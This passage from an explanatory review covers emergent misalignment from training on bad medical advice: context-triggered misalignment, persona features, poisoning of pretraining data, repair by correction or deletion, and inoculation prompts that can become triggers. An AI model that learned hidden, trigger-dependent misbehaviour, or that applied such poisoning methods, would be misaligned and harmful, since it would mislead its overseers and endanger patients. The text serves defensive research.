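Smaller shares of harmful data may do damage that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Less than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer to be formatted as Python code, so the harmless data had mostly taught the model to behave well only in certain contexts.

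These tests did not use medical advice. If the same thing happens with medical advice, a model trained on bad medical data could pass a general safety test and still fail on prompts that resemble that data. For a medical chatbot, that could be most of the prompts it receives.

### A speaker who would give such advice

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to write like all the kinds of people in its training text, including careful experts, villains, con artists and people joking about terrible ideas. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then lower the loss by making the model write more like someone who would give it, and that kind of speaker behaves badly on other subjects too.

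A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose a model treats an answer as coming from a careful adviser with probability 99% and a reckless one with probability 1%. The careful adviser gives bad advice 1% of the time and the reckless one 90% of the time. After one piece of bad advice, the probability that the adviser is reckless is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 48\%$$

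After a second piece of evidence it is about 99%. The example shows how evidence from one subject can affect behaviour on every subject, although training a network does not literally work this way.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to a particular kind of text. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This is much better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly and observed the effect.

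Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening one feature at a time produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns before any harmful fine-tuning, which supports the view that they come from pretraining.

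Researchers still disagree about why training produces the broad change rather than a narrow one. Epifano reports that Soligo and colleagues found a model can learn to give bad advice in just one field, but only if training penalises changes to its other behaviour. The broad solution was more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

### How far correct answers reverse the damage

After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, Wang and colleagues retrained it on good examples. Thirty-five training steps on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

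In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned such rapid recoveries. They trained a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice, and it seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Their test had only eight questions, but their objection is good, because a model can learn to write longer answers without learning to give better advice.

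In Epifano's experiment, a model trained on incorrect medical answers was then trained on 1,712 corrected ones, and its misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on the same number of general chat answers of similar length reduced the rate only to 14.9%. The corrections were also close in length to the answers they replaced, so length probably explains little of the improvement. Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrections of the original answers, so a developer does not need to know exactly which bad answers the model was trained on.

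After the repair, the quality of the model's medical answers was still 10.5 points below the original model's 85.5 out of 100. Epifano did not test whether prompts resembling the bad data would bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. Misalignment was near zero on ordinary prompts but 0.41% on prompts that resembled the code.

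### Misinformation in pretraining data

Wrong medical advice can also enter during pretraining, when developers collect far more text than anyone can read. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where part of the team works.

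That is a far smaller share than the 25% in Wang and colleagues' test, but Alber and colleagues looked for harmful medical content, while Wang and colleagues looked for broad malice. A tiny share of a whole dataset can also be a large share of its text on one subject. In a hypothetical dataset of a trillion words, 0.001% is 10 million words. If the dataset had 20 million accurate words about a drug, adding 10 million false ones would make a third of its text on that drug wrong.

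The most popular open medical benchmarks failed to detect the corrupted models. Epifano's results suggest this happened because the models could still pick the right answer from a list, even though they no longer gave it when a patient asked. Across 17 fine-tuned models, accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, stayed within 0.31 percentage points of the original model's. Yet the score for written medical answers fell from 93.2 to between 36 and 40 in the models trained on the full set of bad advice. (A different grading model produced these scores, so they are not comparable to the 85.5 above.) An exam that covers all of medicine may also include few questions on the corrupted subject.

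Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content. That figure does not account for false alarms, which could be common for new treatments missing from the database.

### Deleting bad answers or correcting them

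Epifano compared the obvious remedy, removing wrong advice before training, with rewriting the same answers to make them correct. The original data contained equal numbers of bad medical answers and harmless chats, and training on it unchanged produced a misalignment rate of 28.5%.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misalignment after deletion | Misalignment after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
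| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers lowered the rate by only 2.2 percentage points. This was partly because Epifano kept the length of training constant, so the model saw the remaining bad answers more often, but deletion still reduced its total exposure to bad answers by about a third. Correction also improved the model's medical advice, since it gave the model examples of right answers, which deletion does not.

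The comparison applies to incomplete clean-ups. If a developer deleted every bad answer, nothing in this training set would cause the problem. The bad answers were easy to find here. When a language model was asked to pick out the 685 most harmful answers, only one of its choices was not from the bad set. Real medical errors are likely to be harder to find, because specialists often disagree about the same patient. A more elaborate method, which tried to trace the model's bad behaviour to individual training examples, did no better than chance on new data.

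In pretraining, deleting flagged documents makes more sense than correcting them. Suppose 100 of 10 million documents contain dangerous misinformation, and a filter catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the good documents, or about 100,000. Deleting those good documents would do little harm, while correcting them would take a lot of work and could introduce new errors.

A third option is to keep a bad answer but leave its most harmful tokens out of the loss. Masud and Parvez (2026) tried this on the same medical data and, according to Epifano, reported large reductions in misalignment. This method suits answers that are mostly right, such as the one with a single wrong number.

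### Training against the wrong answer

Preference training, which teaches some driving planners to reject unsafe paths, can also make a language model less likely to produce a wrong treatment plan than a correct one. Many medical questions have several acceptable answers, so carelessly chosen pairs of preferred and rejected answers could teach the model to reject a reasonable treatment.

The evidence that swapping preference labels works better than deleting the data is mixed. Epifano describes a study by Xiao and Aranguri (2026) of the preference data for OLMo 2, an open model. They identified the pairs most responsible for a harmful behaviour and swapped their labels, so that the previously preferred answers became the rejected ones. This reduced the behaviour more than removing the pairs did, but only at the largest of the three sizes they tried.

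Preference training also has a side effect called squeezing. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research in which prolonged training made even the preferred answers less likely. As with driving planners, the lost probability can go to answers nobody has reviewed, so developers should test what the model writes as well as which of two answers it ranks higher.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers in the training data and adds an instruction to produce them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. When they tested the model without the instruction, its broad misalignment had almost disappeared. The same instruction also worked on two other datasets.

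The likely reason is that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. If the model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, the loss on it is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. If the instruction raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to about 0.5, so training changes the model much less, and what the model still learns is tied to the instruction.

The method has a serious limitation for medicine. Tan and colleagues' models stopped being broadly malicious, but they still wrote insecure code even without the instruction. A medical model that was no longer malicious but still recommended the wrong drug would be just as dangerous to patients.

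A more specific instruction might suppress the bad advice itself. In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." The model later answered in English, often still in capital letters. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions to behave badly often failed to produce bad behaviour, including bad medical advice, perhaps because the original model refused to follow them. Earlier research had linked weaker responses to such instructions with weaker protection against learning the behaviour.

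The instruction can also become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for false answers. When they repeated the instruction in testing, about 22% of the answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written the false training answers itself. In another of their experiments, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring back the behaviour that training was meant to suppress. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which tests defences on data including the bad medical advice, calls inoculation the leading defence against emergent misalignment but treats these triggers as a weakness to fix.

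Hospitals and software companies write their own instructions for the models they use, and a developer cannot foresee them all. A teaching hospital, for example, might reasonably ask a model to play a doctor who makes mistakes. Correcting bad answers is therefore the better first choice when reliable corrections are available. Inoculation is more useful when a developer knows roughly what is wrong with a dataset but cannot fix each answer.

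### How often current models give harmful advice

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, so their rates do not apply to the models that doctors and patients use. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, on cases based on 100 real requests from doctors to specialists. In the 2026 results, following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates.

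Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict. It often counted advice as missing when an answer only implied it, although a doctor might well have inferred it. The cases were outpatient problems difficult enough to need a specialist's opinion, so the rates may not apply to simpler questions or to hospital wards.

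*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a study of actual use in 16 Kenyan clinics, reports that a model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but that harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of patient visits. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those visits, or about 4.6% of all visits. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, but doctors cannot be counted on to catch a model's mistakes.

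*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that models sometimes repeated harmful recommendations from a clinician's reasoning. Removing incorrect advice from the training data would not necessarily prevent this, because the harmful recommendations are in the prompt.

None of these studies traced the harmful advice to wrong answers in the training data, and much of it probably has other causes. In Wu and colleagues' study, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Filtering false statements out of training text would not add the missing advice, and checking an answer's statements against a knowledge graph would not detect the omission. To train against omissions, developers would have to label answers as undesirable for what they leave out. For example, if someone reports a sudden, severe headache,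 a reply that explains how to take a painkiller but does not tell them to seek urgent care would count as a bad demonstration, even if every sentence in it is true.
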